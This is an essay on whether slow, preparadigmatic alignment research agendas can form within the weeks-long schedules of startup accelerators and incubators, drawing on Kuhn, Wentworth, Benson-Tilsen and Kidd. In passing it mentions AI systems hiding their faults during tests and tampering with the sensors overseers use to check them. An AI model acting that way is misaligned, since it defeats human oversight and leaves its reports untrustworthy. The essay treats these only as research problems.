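# Slow agenda formation in alignment research and the pace of accelerator programs

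## What preparadigmatic research is and how accelerators work

Some researchers who work on aligning advanced AI with human aims think it takes years to find out which problem to study. Accelerators for new organizations in their field usually last weeks or months, and many end with a pitch to funders. For example, a researcher might suspect that the field has no usable definition of what it means for a trained network to have a goal, but have no theorem or experiment to show for it. If she joins an accelerator today, she may have to pitch to funders in three months.

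AI alignment is the technical problem of getting highly capable AI systems to act in ways compatible with human values, including in situations nobody tested. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes it from AI safety, the wider effort that also includes company processes and government standards. Alignment is hard to study scientifically because the researcher has to show that something will not happen. An ordinary machine-learning paper can report that a system got 99.9 percent of a test right, but alignment researchers are most interested in the remaining 0.1 percent, and a capable enough system might hide its faults during the test. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he quit his safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough, while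 Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the field is still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

### Kuhn's account of a field without a paradigm

A field is preparadigmatic when its researchers do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards for what counts as progress. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he describes a paradigm as fundamentally a concrete piece of past work, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that was impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Researchers who have a paradigm can take the foundations for granted and work on narrow questions.

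From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of light was generally accepted. One school took light to be particles coming off bodies, another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third also involved something that the eye gave out. Each school treated the observations its own theory handled best as central, and either patched the theory to fit the rest or left them for later. Without shared beliefs to start from, each writer, in Kuhn's words, "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations", and spent as much effort answering other schools as studying light. Kuhn insists that these writers were still scientists, and that Newton drew on concepts and techniques from all the schools.

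His history of electricity shows how such a stage ends. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. One group thought of electricity as a fluid, which didn't explain most of the known facts about attraction and repulsion well. But the idea led them to try bottling it, and in the early 1740s this produced the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar became the best argument for his own theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Anyone judging the fluid theory by its early record would have had good reason to drop it, but the other electricians were persuaded by a result they could recognize without first accepting the theory.

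Kuhn places electricians' shift to a shared paradigm somewhere between 1740 and 1780, and calls the road to a firm consensus "extraordinarily arduous". But we can't infer how long one person needs to find a promising line of work from the decades a whole field took to agree. Franklin, for example, took up the Leyden jar almost as soon as he began working on electricity.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, the independent researcher John Wentworth calls alignment preparadigmatic because he thinks researchers lack both the answers and the right frames for the problem. They are trying to solve a problem that mostly hasn't happened yet, on technology nobody has invented. Finding the frames is therefore part of the job, and newcomers should expect to plan their own research without a template. Wentworth quotes Kuhn's passage on optics and concludes that researchers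 in a preparadigmatic field have to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, tools and strategy to people who share none of them. He regards this as a necessary step toward a paradigm.

Kuhn argues that a paradigm wins because it does better than its rivals on a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute. Franklin won over other electrical researchers by solving such problems, rather than by explaining his framework more patiently. If Kuhn is right, funders who ask for results are asking for what eventually ends the preparadigmatic stage, and the disagreement is about when they should ask.

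The label "preparadigmatic" fits some parts of alignment better than others. Keenan's *Pre-paradigmatic* applies it to alignment generally and to agent foundations in particular, the theoretical study of what goals and agents are. Keenan adds that agent foundations researchers broadly agree on which cluster of phenomena needs a paradigm. Researchers who experiment on existing models have more in common than that. Many of them, for instance, build small test cases of misbehavior and compare remedies on them.

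### Conceptual research and the research agenda

In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) divides the field into two kinds of work. Conceptual research tries to reduce confusion about ideas such as deception and power-seeking, and looks for approaches to the problems this raises. Applied research tests such ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields, such as reinforcement learning, to alignment questions. He considered both necessary, but thought applied work had by then "completely dwarfed" conceptual work in people, publications and prestige, partly because universities teach the skills it needs and the big machine-learning conferences accept its papers.

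In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts the work by how people can check it. He calls research conceptual if nobody can evaluate it with experimental feedback or formal methods. Here, the term means work on what the alignment problem is and how to frame it, done mainly by argument and mathematics. The two definitions differ on mathematics. A reader can check a proof line by line and still have to argue about whether its definitions capture the original concern. It seems best to count that argument, and the mathematics that serves it, as conceptual.

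A research agenda consists of a problem, a reason to think it matters, a method, and an order of work. Wentworth's advice to people seeking grants covers similar points: the choice of problems and tools, the expected results, and the long-term vision. LibParlor, a training site for researchers, adds that an agenda spans several projects and stays open to revision. Agenda formation is the period in which a researcher finds and revises these parts, before anyone else can take on part of the work.

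The early program of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that for years made up most of the alignment field, shows how a research agenda differs from a question. "How should a reasoner think about itself?" is a question. The agenda also included MIRI's reasons for asking it and a plan for using the answer, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI described in a comment on adamShimi's post. MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how one might align a very general AI system and immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals. They took those puzzles as a sign of deeper confusion about reasoning and decision-making, and expected that resolving it would help people steer toward AI designs whose inner workings they could understand. They planned to work on the puzzles first and then return to the sketch. A business plan built on the same question would have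 to name a customer, a price and a date by which sales cover costs, but a theory of self-reference has no obvious customer.

MIRI had an agenda, but it was hard to understand from outside. Bensinger concedes that MIRI did "a terrible job" of explaining it, and adamShimi, who worked in the same field, had the impression that it was more about building a perfectly rational AI than an aligned one. MIRI lacked a legible result, meaning an output that an outsider can recognize as progress without sharing the researcher's framework.

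### The accelerator, step by step

Paul Graham founded Y Combinator, the first startup accelerator, in 2005. In *Accelerating Startups* (2014), Cohen and Hochberg define an accelerator as a fixed-term program that mentors and teaches a cohort of ventures and ends in a public pitch. The US Small Business Administration's definition, in its Office of Advocacy's *Innovation Accelerators* (2014), adds that the program invests in exchange for equity, a share of ownership. Most accelerators do this, but Cohen and Hochberg also count nonprofit programs that pay a stipend and take no equity.

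An accelerator program begins with selection. Top programs accept as few as one applicant in a hundred, so organizers need some way to tell good applicants from bad before the program starts. Applicants don't need a good product. According to Y Combinator's *What Happens at YC*, some of its startups arrive before the founders have begun work. Selection can then rest on the people, so our researcher with her suspicion might well get in.

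The cohort then starts and finishes together. Cohen and Hochberg find that this creates unusually strong bonds between founders, who often work seven days a week at a pace they could not keep up for longer. A common end date makes sense if most of the projects can make meaningful progress in the same three months, whatever state they started in.

Accelerators invest in the companies they admit. In Cohen and Hochberg's figures from 2012, the average stipend was about $23,000 and the average stake was 6 percent. That gives a team a short runway (the time it can continue on the money it has), after which it must convince someone else to fund the project. Y Combinator now invests $500,000 in each company, $125,000 of it for 7 percent and the rest on terms set by later investment. Wentworth gives his income from independent research as about $90,000 a year. At that rate, $500,000 would support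 one person for more than five years, but Y Combinator invests it in companies that it wants to see "really take off".

Mentoring is heaviest at the start. Some programs schedule founders to meet up to 75 mentors in the first month, four or five a day, while others give them a list of names. Such meetings work if an experienced stranger can grasp the project quickly and say something useful about it. That seems plausible for a payroll app, but a researcher with an unfamiliar theory of goals would probably spend most of the meeting explaining it.

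Many founders also set weekly growth targets. According to Fortune (2024), Graham's essay on startup growth describes 5 to 7 percent a week as the basic requirement and 10 percent as exceptional. In Zerner's summary of the same essay, founders growing at 1 percent have probably not yet worked out what they are doing. Over eleven weeks, 7 percent a week roughly doubles the number of users, while 1 percent adds about 12 percent. Graham also argues that founders who pursue a growth target will change their plan until they meet it, and that whatever keeps growing at 10 percent a week is almost certainly a better idea than the original one. This assumes that a good idea produces measurable growth within weeks.

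*Startups and growth* quotes Graham's comparison of founding a startup to becoming a research scientist, since neither person knows in advance which problems can be solved. The comparison seems right about the uncertainty, but a founder can measure progress by counting users every week, while a researcher who is still looking for the right definition of a goal has nothing comparable to count.

The program ends with demo day, when the cohort presents to investors, or to donors if the program is charitable. Participants mostly have to show traction, meaning early visible evidence that a project is working, such as customers, contracts, publications or funding. Y Combinator describes the eleven weeks before demo day as the most important part of the program, and it sets the dates well ahead. In December 2025 it announced four demo days for 2026, the last on December 2. Demo day is the most demanding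 step for an unfinished project, because people who have not followed the work must be able to see its quality on a particular day.

Some graduates then raise follow-on funding. In the 2012 figures, an average of 41 percent of a program's graduates raised $350,000 or more within a year, with a range of 5 to 78 percent between programs. Only 4 percent had sold their company or taken it public for $1 million or more by the end of 2011, but the programs were too young to be judged by this. Investors therefore commit money long before they know how a company will turn out, based on traction, which can mislead.

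Donors to alignment research have less evidence to judge by. Navaie coded ten alignment papers from the applied side of the field and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. This is weak evidence, since it rests on ten papers and one coder, but conceptual work is even harder to check from outside. Cohen and Hochberg list quicker failure as a possible benefit of accelerators, because founders can move on to something better. But after three months, a donor could not easily tell whether our researcher's idea had failed or was just slow to develop.

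### Incubators, accelerators and fellowships

"Incubator" has an older meaning that causes confusion. Cohen and Hochberg use it for shared offices where young firms pay reduced rent, stay for one to five years and get some shelter from the market. In AI safety, the word usually means a program that helps people find an idea, a co-founder and first funding for a new organization or research direction, so the organizers may have to back people before there is a project to judge. Catalyze Impact, for example, ran a pilot with eleven organizations in London in the winter of 2024/25, and it admitted founders of both companies and nonprofits.

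Accelerators usually take in teams that are further along. Seldon Lab planned its second batch, in San Francisco from January to April 2026, for five to ten teams working on AI security. It aimed to help them develop a product that sells and raise further funding. Six teams were on the schedule for its demo day on April 16.

A mentored research fellowship, such as MATS, places a newcomer with an established researcher for some months and does not require anyone to found anything. The fellow often works on a problem that the mentor chose. A mentor who already shares the framework can judge the work sooner than an investor could, because the mentor can recognize a good half-finished idea that would mean nothing to an investor. The fellow can also do useful work without forming an agenda, and Wentworth excludes mentored routes from what he calls independent research in the broader sense for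 roughly this reason.

### Two meanings of "timelines"

People who discuss these programs use "timelines" in two unrelated senses. Cohen and Hochberg use it for the length of a program when they write of "established timelines and strict graduation dates". Alignment researchers with "short timelines" expect advanced AI soon, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

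The arrival of AGI has no known date, unlike an accelerator's demo day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI forecasting itself as preparadigmatic in Kuhn's sense, since forecasters lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. Their estimates still affect research plans. Bensinger gives shortening timelines as the biggest reason MIRI began to diversify. Its researchers still thought further work on their original agenda would be useful, but they had come to think it more likely that they would not have time to finish the core of it.

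## The case that alignment agendas need years to form

MIRI's researchers feared that they would run out of time before finishing their agenda, while Wentworth worries that most newcomers never start on a hard problem. He had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster, but in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) he calls that hope "basically dead". Researchers have started to share some approaches, but he thinks they gathered around problems that are easy to work on and neglected the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

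Wentworth calls this streetlighting, meaning choosing problems because they are easy to make progress on, not because they matter most. The word comes from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth takes it as given that most alignment research is like this, links to earlier posts that argue the point, and asks how it happened. His explanation begins with two people in a program that lasts a few months.

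### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees at a mid-tier university. Each joins a program such as MATS or gets a short grant. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check it. After a few months she understands much better why ELK is hard, realizes that she isn't making progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob picks debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws. He produces some small but tangible outputs and feels that he is making progress, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him.

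Nobody in Wentworth's story behaves badly. Alice is honest about her results. The funders reward progress because they can see it, while the effect of Bob's work on humanity's survival is very hard to measure. But if the same thing happens to hundreds of newcomers, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones.

Wentworth thinks something similar happens at AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and also needs a safety strategy. One safety thinker tells the executive that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds a view that, if read loosely, leaves room for racing, and the executive adopts a version even more favorable to it. Accelerators could have the same effect if they favor agendas that investors already like, although Wentworth doesn't make this argument.

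An unsigned LessWrong review of the post objects that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". The value of a month's work depends on how important the problem is and how likely the work is to make a difference. If Alice really has no traction, another year on ELK might be worth nothing, however much ELK matters. In that case, the program helped her by letting her find out quickly. Wentworth agrees that she judged her own position correctly, and he says the selection story is compatible with the easy problems being the right ones. His harsher conclusion rests on his separate judgment that Bob's work on debate doesn't address any likely bottleneck, so someone who believes in debate could use the same story to argue that Bob chose well.

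I think the tractability objection works well for Alice but less well for ELK. After a few months, she learned that *she* had no traction. If nobody can get traction on ELK in a few months, but some people could in three years, her experience is weak evidence about whether the problem is tractable.

The same review cites a comment by Leo Gao, who points out that most work in many fields is bad, partly because of poor incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. So Wentworth can't infer from widespread streetlighting that the field has stalled. Much of the AI field, for example, used to look down on simply making neural networks bigger, yet doing so led to progress. But the people who scaled up networks could show a skeptical funder their falling error rates, which conceptual researchers can't do.

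### What an early cut does to the mix of projects

A small model shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose a funder starts with ten hard projects and ten easy ones, and after *T* months keeps only those with a legible result. A hard project takes 30 months on average to get its first legible result, and an easy one takes 3. The waiting times are exponential, so a project without a result always has the same chance of getting one in the next month. If the average wait is *m* months, the fraction of projects with a result by month *T* is 1 − e^(−*T*/*m*).

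With a cut at 3 months, 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent, of the hard projects survive, against 63 percent of the easy ones. The funder keeps about 0.95 hard projects and 6.3 easy ones, so the hard share falls from 50 percent to 13 percent. Later cuts do less damage:

| Cut after | Hard projects left | Easy projects left | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.95 | 6.3 | 13% |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 8.6 | 17% |
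| 12 months | 3.3 | 9.8 | 25% |
| 24 months | 5.5 | 10.0 | 36% |
| 60 months | 8.6 | 10.0 | 46% |

Bob's funders renew their support more than once. If they want a new result every 3 months and the average waits stay the same, about 0.09 hard projects and 4 easy ones remain after two rounds, and hard projects have fallen to 2 percent of the total.

All these numbers are invented. The model also assumes that every project eventually gets a result, that nobody switches problems to please the funder, and that the funder sees only results. A funder who could understand a hard project's unfinished notes would lose fewer good projects. "Hard" here means only slow, so the model doesn't show that the hard projects are the valuable ones.

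The exponential waiting times imply that a researcher who has worked for two years without a result is no closer to one than on her first day. A funder therefore loses nothing by dropping her, as long as someone else with an equally good hard project can take her place. Suppose the funder pays all twenty projects until the cut. A cut at 3 months uses 60 researcher-months, or about 63 for each hard project that survives. A cut at 24 months uses 480, or about 87 for each. The funder would therefore spend fewer researcher-months on each hard result by running short programs repeatedly with new people.

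Suppose instead that a hard project has three stages, in which the researcher finds the question, then the right concepts, and then a result. Each stage takes 10 months on average, again with exponential waits. The total still averages 30 months, but hardly anyone finishes all three stages early. At 3 months the funder keeps about 0.04 hard projects and uses about 1,700 researcher-months for each one. At 24 months the funder keeps 4.3 and uses about 112 researcher-months for each.

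With 480 researcher-months, this funder can run eight short rounds, covering 160 projects in total, and expect about 0.3 hard results and 51 easy ones. It could instead expect about 4.3 hard results and 10 easy ones from a single 24-month round. The long round is better if a hard result is worth more than about ten easy ones.

The case for patience therefore assumes that months of work without a result build toward one, and that hard results are worth much more than easy ones. Wentworth would surely accept both assumptions. The reviewer who defends tractability could accept the first and still doubt the second.

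### Flinching away

Newcomers drift toward easy problems before any funder has judged them, so selection by funders can't be the whole explanation. Wentworth describes a third researcher, Carol, who also starts on ELK. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could then detect the problem, so researchers couldn't fix it by trial and error. Carol briefly wonders whether one could do without accurate sensor feedback altogether. Wentworth sees this as the first time Carol thinks about the core of the problem. But she doesn't see where to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier.

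In Wentworth's account, the researcher finds reasons for working on an easier version of the problem after she has chosen it. She might add an assumption that removes the difficulty, say that the easier version is still useful progress, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most commonly, he says, she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

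The evidence for this is thin, and Wentworth concedes that he is speculating about what other people are thinking. He mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt, which "apparently" produced the same behavior very reliably. But a puzzle level has a solution that somebody designed, and Carol's problem might not have one. He also says that people who flinch can always find another rationalization, which makes the theory hard to test. Scientists simplify problems all the time, often rightly, and a researcher with a good reason to begin with a simpler version will sound the same as one without.

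But if the flinch is real, a deadline probably makes it worse, because Carol has little reason to keep staring at a blank wall when she has to pitch in eleven weeks.

### Years of study before starting

Wentworth thinks that some people don't flinch because they see ways to make progress where Carol sees none. He mainly has in mind physicists and the sort of people who attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He thinks the work requires roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He says most newcomers are well below that level because the field recruits through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He tried to train people and concluded that there "just isn't a substitute for years of technical study."

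*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, his earlier guide, suggests why study might help. He advises newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field lack, and says he got a lot of insight into agency from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. Someone who knows many tools is more likely to recognize when one fits a problem.

This sounds plausible to me, but the support is mostly Wentworth's experience of training people and his impression of who makes progress. He doesn't compare the later work of people with different backgrounds. The reviewer who defended tractability also says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. The requirement isn't a credential, since Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree himself, though he took an unusually large number of technical courses.

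The need for years of study is an argument against programs that aim to have a recent graduate form an original agenda in one summer. It isn't an argument against all short programs, since a three-month accelerator could admit a physicist who has already spent ten years learning physics.

### Years of forming the agenda

The claim that even a well-prepared researcher needs years to work out what to do would cause serious trouble for accelerators. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who did research at MIRI and spent about a decade trying to solve alignment, gives the strongest version of it in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, from November 2025. He assumes nobody is remotely close to knowing how to go about finding a solution. A newcomer can't read up on the open problems and choose one, because the field hasn't stated them well. She has to work out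 how to think about alignment while working on it.

Benson-Tilsen's main exercise is a game with a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AI, and the breaker looks for the fundamental reason why it can't work. He wants newcomers to break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then come up with one or two new ones and break those. He thinks they should do this perhaps five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He recommends that beginners work on full proposals rather than components, because someone who designs only one part of a system can easily move the difficulty into another part without noticing. When a proposal fails, he also wants them to generalize boldly from it, with a claim such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then attack that claim.

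If this works, the months without a result still build on each other, as in the three-stage version of the model, because each failure rules out a whole family of later ideas. But after a year the researcher's main product might be a list of designs she no longer believes in, which is hard to present on a demo day. Benson-Tilsen also tells researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding, and then to doubt it quickly and thoroughly. This is difficult for a researcher who is preparing to pitch the idea.

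Benson-Tilsen expects the most important problems to be illegible, and so to attract less money, mentorship and collaboration. A commenter points out that the ability to work on them is illegible too, sometimes even to the person who has it. Many people believe they are good at big-picture thinking, and most of them are wrong. If newcomers can prove themselves only by first succeeding in more conventional technical research, experienced people from other fields probably won't bother. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this is a big problem and doesn't claim to have a solution.

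He suggests that the obvious test is to pay newcomers to investigate from scratch for one to four years, though he calls this expensive for everyone involved. He has also suggested a cheaper version to about ten people, in which they take some job, spend five hours a week on original alignment thinking, and do more if it starts to go well. That might have worked for a few people who ended up at MIRI, including him, and some of them had jobs unrelated to AI safety. But he guesses that people usually adopt their employer's opinions or lose the energy for a serious inquiry of their own.

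We should treat these durations as testimony. Benson-Tilsen says that he gives his advice without evidence or justification, and that he doesn't know whether his mentoring has succeeded. Ten years of work on a problem that remains unsolved could mean that the problem needs more than ten years or that the approach is wrong, and we can't tell which from his account.

Wentworth's history suggests a much shorter period. According to *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he left his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things over the next year, and settled on alignment and agency. He had his first grant in late 2019. He guesses that someone with his background who knew from the start that they wanted to enter the field would need only "a few months", which is about the length of an accelerator.

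Wentworth didn't start from zero, though, because he had been writing on LessWrong and researching some agency problems before he quit. And a grant shows that a funder found his plan convincing, not that he had finished working out his agenda. I suspect the process often has three parts: years of general study, a few months to reach a first plan that other people can understand, and then years of revision. If so, a three-month program might fit the middle part quite well, and would do harm mainly if it made the researcher commit to her first plan.

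The history of science gives some support to the slow view. Einstein recalled that he came across the paradox behind special relativity at sixteen, about ten years before he published the theory. A commenter on *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation*, a post about Hasok Chang's history of temperature measurement, suggests that outsiders underestimate such delays because scientific ideas are far harder to come up with than to understand, so they look obvious afterwards. People who learned about evolution at school often can't see why it took Darwin years to realize that organisms that reproduce more have more influence on their descendants. A funder who has only seen finished ideas could easily underestimate how long unfinished ones will take. But Einstein and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and we don't hear much about people who stayed confused for ten years and found nothing.

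Chang's own subject, the measurement of temperature, gives a more mixed lesson. The first people who tried to measure temperature needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, to compare their instruments. But they couldn't check that a point was fixed without a thermometer. Even water turned out to boil in several phases, over which the temperature can vary. They started with imperfect instruments instead of trying to work everything out in advance, improved them, and then used the better instruments to correct their original assumptions. This took a long time, but they had instruments and measurements to show along the way. An agenda can also form slowly and still give an outsider something to look at in the first few months, at least if experiments in its field give feedback as readily as experiments on heat do.

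### Independence and feedback

"Independent" research can mean research that doesn't follow an existing agenda, or research done alone. The argument for slow agenda formation depends only on the first meaning.

Benson-Tilsen cares a great deal about independence from other people's assumptions. He tells newcomers to assume they already defer to others on many important questions, then to find and investigate those questions one at a time. Otherwise they may work for years without doubting an assumption that determines what they work on, and by then they are stuck. For the same reason, his reading list is very short. It is mostly the less mathematical writing on alignment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder.

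*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* gives nearly the opposite advice on reading. Wentworth thinks newcomers need to read quite a lot, to avoid repeating failed strategies and to learn enough jargon to explain their own. He cites adamShimi's warning that newcomers who try to be original usually choose the same obvious path as everyone before them. Benson-Tilsen sees a similar danger when a newcomer asks "what even is alignment?" She might be asking a deep question, but she might also be using it to avoid hearing what an experienced researcher is trying to tell her.

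Neither of them recommends solitude. Wentworth tells newcomers to post their ideas publicly and to ask experienced researchers directly for comments, because many of them ignore posts they don't find promising. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he wants physicists who move into alignment to form a community mostly separate from the current field, so that they encourage each other to work on the core problems. Darwin and Einstein didn't work in isolation either. Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with the mathematics of general relativity.

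Researchers who go too far in this direction lose feedback. People often go wrong in long chains of abstract reasoning, and a researcher with her own framework has few colleagues who could tell her where. The builder and breaker game helps a little, but if she plays both parts, she will have the same blind spots in each. Separate communities can have blind spots as well. According to the critical review of Wentworth's postmortem, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the people around ILIAD, accused him of not making the effort to understand the work he was criticizing.

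An accelerator would give the researcher who has a suspicion about goals more people to talk to, which she probably needs. Whether she stays independent depends on who they are. The cohort might be close to the separate community that Wentworth wants if everyone in it works on core problems, but one that expects her to have customers by April is likely to change her mind about what to work on.

### Doubts about the Kuhnian frame

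Much of this case depends on the idea that alignment is preparadigmatic. But if Kuhn is right about how paradigms gain acceptance, Wentworth might be wrong to want researchers to put so much effort into explaining their frames. Our researcher could instead ask people in several camps which problems they consider important, then use her own framework to solve one. Those people could be impressed without accepting her view of goals, and a program would have a definite result to look for at the end.

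I think this is a good argument against long public debates about frames, but a weaker one against long preparation, because she still has to develop her framework until it can solve someone else's problem.

Some people think Kuhn's framework is overused. A commenter quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019) says that Kuhn keeps returning to a handful of atypical examples, and that most sciences work differently from fundamental physics. The commenter argues that a single theory of science can't usefully cover both physics and molecular biology, for instance. Another commenter, under *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation*, complains that Kuhn's ideas have no clear empirical support beyond his own case studies, but could be persuaded by a study that defined terms such as "paradigm" precisely and tested them on data since the 1960s.

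Kindi (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn’s Model*, replies to this kind of criticism that Kuhn never put forward a hypothesis that needs empirical support. If so, the lack of data isn't a fault in Kuhn's model, but then nobody can use the model as evidence for how long an alignment agenda takes to form. The argument has to rest instead on what we know about alignment.

The commenter who wanted data also thinks that agents will be more like organisms than gases, with no simple laws to discover. If so, researchers would understand the broad picture fairly early and spend most of their time on mechanisms they can already discuss. The same commenter says that researchers previously had no artificial agents to study, so they couldn't start building testable theories of them. Such agents now exist, so a researcher can look for a result sooner than MIRI could when it began.

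This commenter thinks complex engineering, such as the Apollo program, is a better model for AI safety than Kuhn's physics. Physicists without a shared paradigm may disagree about what counts as progress, whereas people in AI safety mostly agree that they want a superintelligent system that is good for humanity but are confused about how to get it. A large engineering project can assign parts of the work to teams with deadlines, and short programs would suit that kind of work well.

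In the comments under his advice, Benson-Tilsen also compares alignment to reaching the moon, but starting from the technology of ancient Greece. He likens most current alignment research to making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some research into how AI models work internally is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Most agent foundations research is like mathematicians "screwing around", which builds up to calculus, but only after a very long time.

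The Apollo engineers could plan a moon landing because they had Newton's mechanics, which the ancient Greeks lacked. If alignment still lacks a comparable foundation, nobody can divide up the work yet, even if everyone agrees on the goal. But the analogy also weakens the case for patient funding. Benson-Tilsen imagines that some approach, unknown to him or anyone else, could solve alignment within 50 years. On that scale, a two-year grant would hardly be better than a three-month one, and he thinks stopping research on AGI capabilities is more important than trying to solve alignment.

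## The case that short programs find founders early

People who run short programs can argue that an agenda that takes years to form doesn't have to be ready by demo day, because the programs mainly produce information about people. After three months, the organizers know more about who should get two years of funding to develop one and who would be better off doing something else.

### What a few months can show

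Suppose our researcher brings her suspicion about goals to an incubator. Nobody there will find out in three months whether the field lacks a usable definition of a goal, but the organizers will see whether she contacts the people most likely to prove her wrong before anyone tells her to. They can also watch how she handles disagreements with a possible co-founder, which they couldn't do in an interview. If a critic finds a hole in her plan in week four, they will know whether she is still defending the plan in week ten. If she persuades a good engineer to leave a job for the project, they will know she can recruit, whatever the project's merits.

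Some of these signs are harder to interpret than they look. Benson-Tilsen wants researchers to break their own proposals and move on, so an organizer might be pleased to see a participant drop an idea within a week. But Wentworth's Carol also drops an idea quickly, because she can't see where to start on it. To tell the two cases apart, the organizer has to understand the idea well enough to know whether it was bad.

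It is hard to find out in three months whether a founder chose the right problem. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he compared how quickly feedback arrives in different kinds of work. When Habryka changes how posts become popular on LessWrong, he can see within weeks what people read. A safety researcher might release a report every six months to two years, and then wait even longer to learn whether it helped.

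Chen's own incubator, Surplus, suits projects with fast feedback. He planned it as a three-month program for 10 to 20 founders, mainly those building software such as tools for better reasoning or grantmaking. He prefers for-profit companies because needing revenue gives them more feedback from reality. Such a team could learn within three months whether anybody wants its product, which is too little time for our researcher to learn whether her theory is right.

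### Kidd's argument for more founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, makes a broader case for founders in general, including people who set up training programs. Agendas are only part of his argument. A researcher adds one person's work to the field, while a founder who recruits and trains ten researchers also adds theirs.

Kidd discusses what it would take for the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which means growing by 33 to 78 percent a year. He says that the research talent MATS deploys grows by only 25 percent a year, or about sixfold over eight years. Applications from would-be mentors grow by 50 percent a year, or by 120 percent according to the Effective Altruism Forum version of the same post. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but in both versions applications grow at least twice as fast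 as deployed talent. Kidd concludes that the field is mainly short of training programs and founders.

He thinks the field's incentives make this worse. Researchers tend to get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, so a person who could be either a researcher or a founder will usually choose research. He also thinks temperament matters, because the people most worried about AI catastrophe tend to be skeptical, risk-averse and theoretical, which doesn't win over investors. If he's right, our researcher probably won't volunteer to found anything, and a program that looks for founders among people like her could find some whom nobody else would.

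Kidd disagrees with the objection that the field has too few good ideas to employ more people, and lists agendas that he thinks could absorb many more researchers. If ideas are scarce, he adds, the field should take a "hits-based approach", which means funding many attempts and expecting a few successes to make up for the failures. He wants more prizes for ideas and more agenda incubators, such as Refine and the residency run by the research groups PIBBSS and Iliad.

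If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of producing an important agenda, 50 independent attempts have about a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. But 50 people who learned the same framework from the same mentors might all fail for the same reason. Even if one of them does produce an important agenda, it could take years for anyone to recognize it.

A commenter under Kidd's post objects that hits-based investing works for startups because investors can't lose more than they invest, whereas an AI safety organization can make the world worse. As an example, another commenter, who helped MIRI with recruiting from 2018 to 2020, says their clearest effect on any workshop participant was leading that person to quit an unrelated job to make AI more capable at OpenAI. Kidd thinks most safety startups would struggle to do much harm, given how much effort already goes into AI capabilities.

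Kidd declares an "obvious" conflict of interest because he is a founder and field-builder in AI safety. He also says he wrote the post with ChatGPT and that it contains a lot of "hot takes" with less support than he would like. His post doesn't compare founders who went through a program with similar people who didn't. His main example is a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021/22. He thinks that without it he would have struggled to make the contacts that helped MATS grow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, makes a stronger claim in MATS's advertisement for its summer 2026 program, saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." These accounts are reasons to think short programs help some founders get started, but we can't tell from them how many people whose ideas form slowly left the same programs without one.

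### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The kind of person a program is looking for matters a great deal. Kidd uses three types from *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), a MATS report Kidd edited. Carson Jones and a contributor who signs as yams wrote most of it, drawing on anonymous interviews with 31 senior people in the field.

Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments. Most can design and run experiments, but they use their own theories to choose which ones to run. The report's examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez, are strong experimenters who learn quickly from one result what to try next. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do some of it, but are at their best managing people and projects. The report treats these as rough types, and experienced researchers often fit more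 than one.

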